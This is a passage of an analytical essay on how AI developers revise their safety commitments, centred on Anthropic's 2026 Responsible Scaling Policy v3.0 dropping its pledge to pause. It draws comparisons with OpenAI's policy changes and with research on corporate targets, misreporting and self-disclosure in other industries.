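The theory predicts that people at AI developers will discuss a safety commitment mainly in terms of schedules, costs and legal exposure. It also gives a reason to worry about SB 53's $1 million cap on penalties, because a rich company could see the penalty as the price of an early release. Emails in which staff asked whether a claim was honest and changed it for that reason would be evidence against the theory. The 1,386 signatures on July's open letter show that many employees still see AI safety as a moral question, but not how the people who write company claims discuss them.

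### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the best-known commitment in any developer's safety framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had set out the safeguards needed at each level of model capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version, from September 2023, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

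Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the terms.

| Question | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What if the safeguards aren't ready? | Pause until they are | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| What must the company achieve? | Safeguards strong enough for each capability level | Public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments" |
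| What about the strictest safeguards? | Part of Anthropic's own policy | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| How does it report the risks? | Mainly through reports on particular models or safeguards | A Risk Report on its models every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress. In the first, it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic can't yet match their safeguards. Neither applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when people most wanted the old pledge to hold.

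Some of the new terms are stricter. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, its board and the separate trust that elects most of the board must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge any significant risks its models pose, even if other companies' models add more.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become less interested in safety rules. And one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if a careful developer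 paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky helped invent responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the old policy had put "enormous" pressure on staff to find that models were below its thresholds, because crossing one could force a damaging pause. He had felt the pressure himself, though he didn't think staff had made unreasonable decisions. If he is right, the policy's strictness made it harder for staff to report honestly.

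Karnofsky and Anthropic emphasized different reasons for the revision. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Karnofsky wrote that the revision was primarily meant to fix design flaws, and that weak regulation was not new. Both accounts can be true, because a flaw that makes a company pause alone matters much more when it has competitors.

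### The critics' case

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many close observers had concluded that Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some had concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything now. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already warned in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as quoted by Gallagher.

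Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he concedes that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause alone, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". This admission matters because misreporting doesn't require intent. The policy's own summary of its October 2024 version also described a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, with no exception for what competitors did.

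The revision fits poorly with the decoupling theory, because a company that had already separated its policy from its work could have left the old text alone and ignored it. Karnofsky describes a policy that was distorting plans and risk assessments every day, which suggests that people took it seriously. But Anthropic rewrote the policy before the most expensive requirements applied, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept its pledge in the situation it was written for.

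The six-week delay in November offers some evidence about what replaced it. Critics had expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to disrupt its business much. Anthropic then delayed a model on its own and said it could extend the delay in January if it wasn't satisfied. In the same essay, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next, while Anthropic will try 14 days itself, as Nolan reports. So far the company has been willing to accept modest disruption alone but wants everyone to share any larger disruption, much as version 3.0 would lead one to expect.

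### Announced and silent revisions

When Anthropic revised its pledge, it published the new text on the day it took effect, explained the change and kept the old versions online. Its policy requires the same-day publication and a changelog recording the differences. Anyone who had relied on the pledge could at least find out that it was gone, though this was little help to someone who had taken a job because of it.

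OpenAI handled a smaller change very differently in January 2024, when it removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. In its note on the update, OpenAI said the policies were now clearer and more specific. The Intercept noticed the removal and reported it. After a journalist asked about the change, OpenAI gave a decent explanation, saying that it still banned using its tools to develop weapons or harm people, but that some national security work fitted its mission.

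Even a published change can be easy to miss. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It called this a "minor revision" and began applying the standard to a model the same month. Karnofsky later wrote that people had disagreed about whether the standard was ever meant to cover such insiders, and that the company would probably have met the easier version even without one of its main new security measures. The amendment may have recorded what most people already intended, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

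The most useful notice of a change would include the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change, and whether the company would have met the old promise. Anthropic links to marked-up comparisons for several small updates but not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. It has since revised the policy four more times, according to the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). At that pace, few outsiders will compare every version themselves.

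### Whether ambitious promises raise practice

A company that promises only what it is certain to deliver will keep its promises, but it may do less. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons would be weaker without the old policy. Building them required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave those teams a reason to. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

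Anthropic also claims to have influenced its competitors, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind about eight. The British government was also pressing developers to publish safety policies at the time, so Anthropic can't take all the credit.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies set up a programme of safety promises called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its US members were improving more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants raised their toxic air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. For most of the period they studied, the programme had no outside audits or real penalties.

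Research on corporate climate targets gives more support to setting ambitious commitments. Frederik Dahlmann, Layla Branicki and Stephen Brammer (2019) found that having a target made no overall difference to a company's emissions, but emissions fell significantly at companies with more ambitious targets, longer timescales and goals for total emissions. This doesn't prove that ambition caused the cuts, since companies that already meant to cut emissions may have chosen harder targets.

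Hard targets can also lead people to misreport their results. In a 2004 experiment by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, people solved word puzzles and marked their own work. Those with a specific goal overstated their results more often than those told to do their best, especially when they had only just missed the goal. Karnofsky described a very similar pressure. The finding is a good reason not to let the team with a target write the only report on whether it was met.

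Anthropic's new roadmap is an attempt to keep the ambition without the threat of a pause. It sets dated goals, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or changed. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in the company's public reward scheme. Anthropic reported reaching it on 6 October, almost three months early. The archive makes it hard to change a goal unnoticed, but Anthropic still decides whether it has met one, and it could finish early because it worked well or because the goal was easy.

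### Whether punishing mistakes hides them

Karnofsky also argues that if people treat every weakened promise as dishonourable, companies will become afraid to admit mistakes and change what isn't working. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected this reaction.

Research on financial forecasts supports part of his argument. In 1995 the US Congress made it harder to sue companies over honest forecasts that turned out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that technology and drug companies then published more forecasts, and that the increase was largest among the companies most at risk of being sued.

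Aviation has similar evidence on admitting errors. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change. Mistakes had not increased sixtyfold, so the old figure was low mostly because controllers were afraid to report them. But these were individual workers reporting slips on the job, and a company that misleads investors for profit has less claim to the same protection.

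The closest comparison is probably with companies that break environmental rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for those that find, report and fix their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to come forward if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. Immunity lowers K and inspections raise p, so both results fit the disclosure rule. Someone who wants developers to admit their mistakes therefore has good reason to be lenient with those that report promptly and to keep looking for those that don't.
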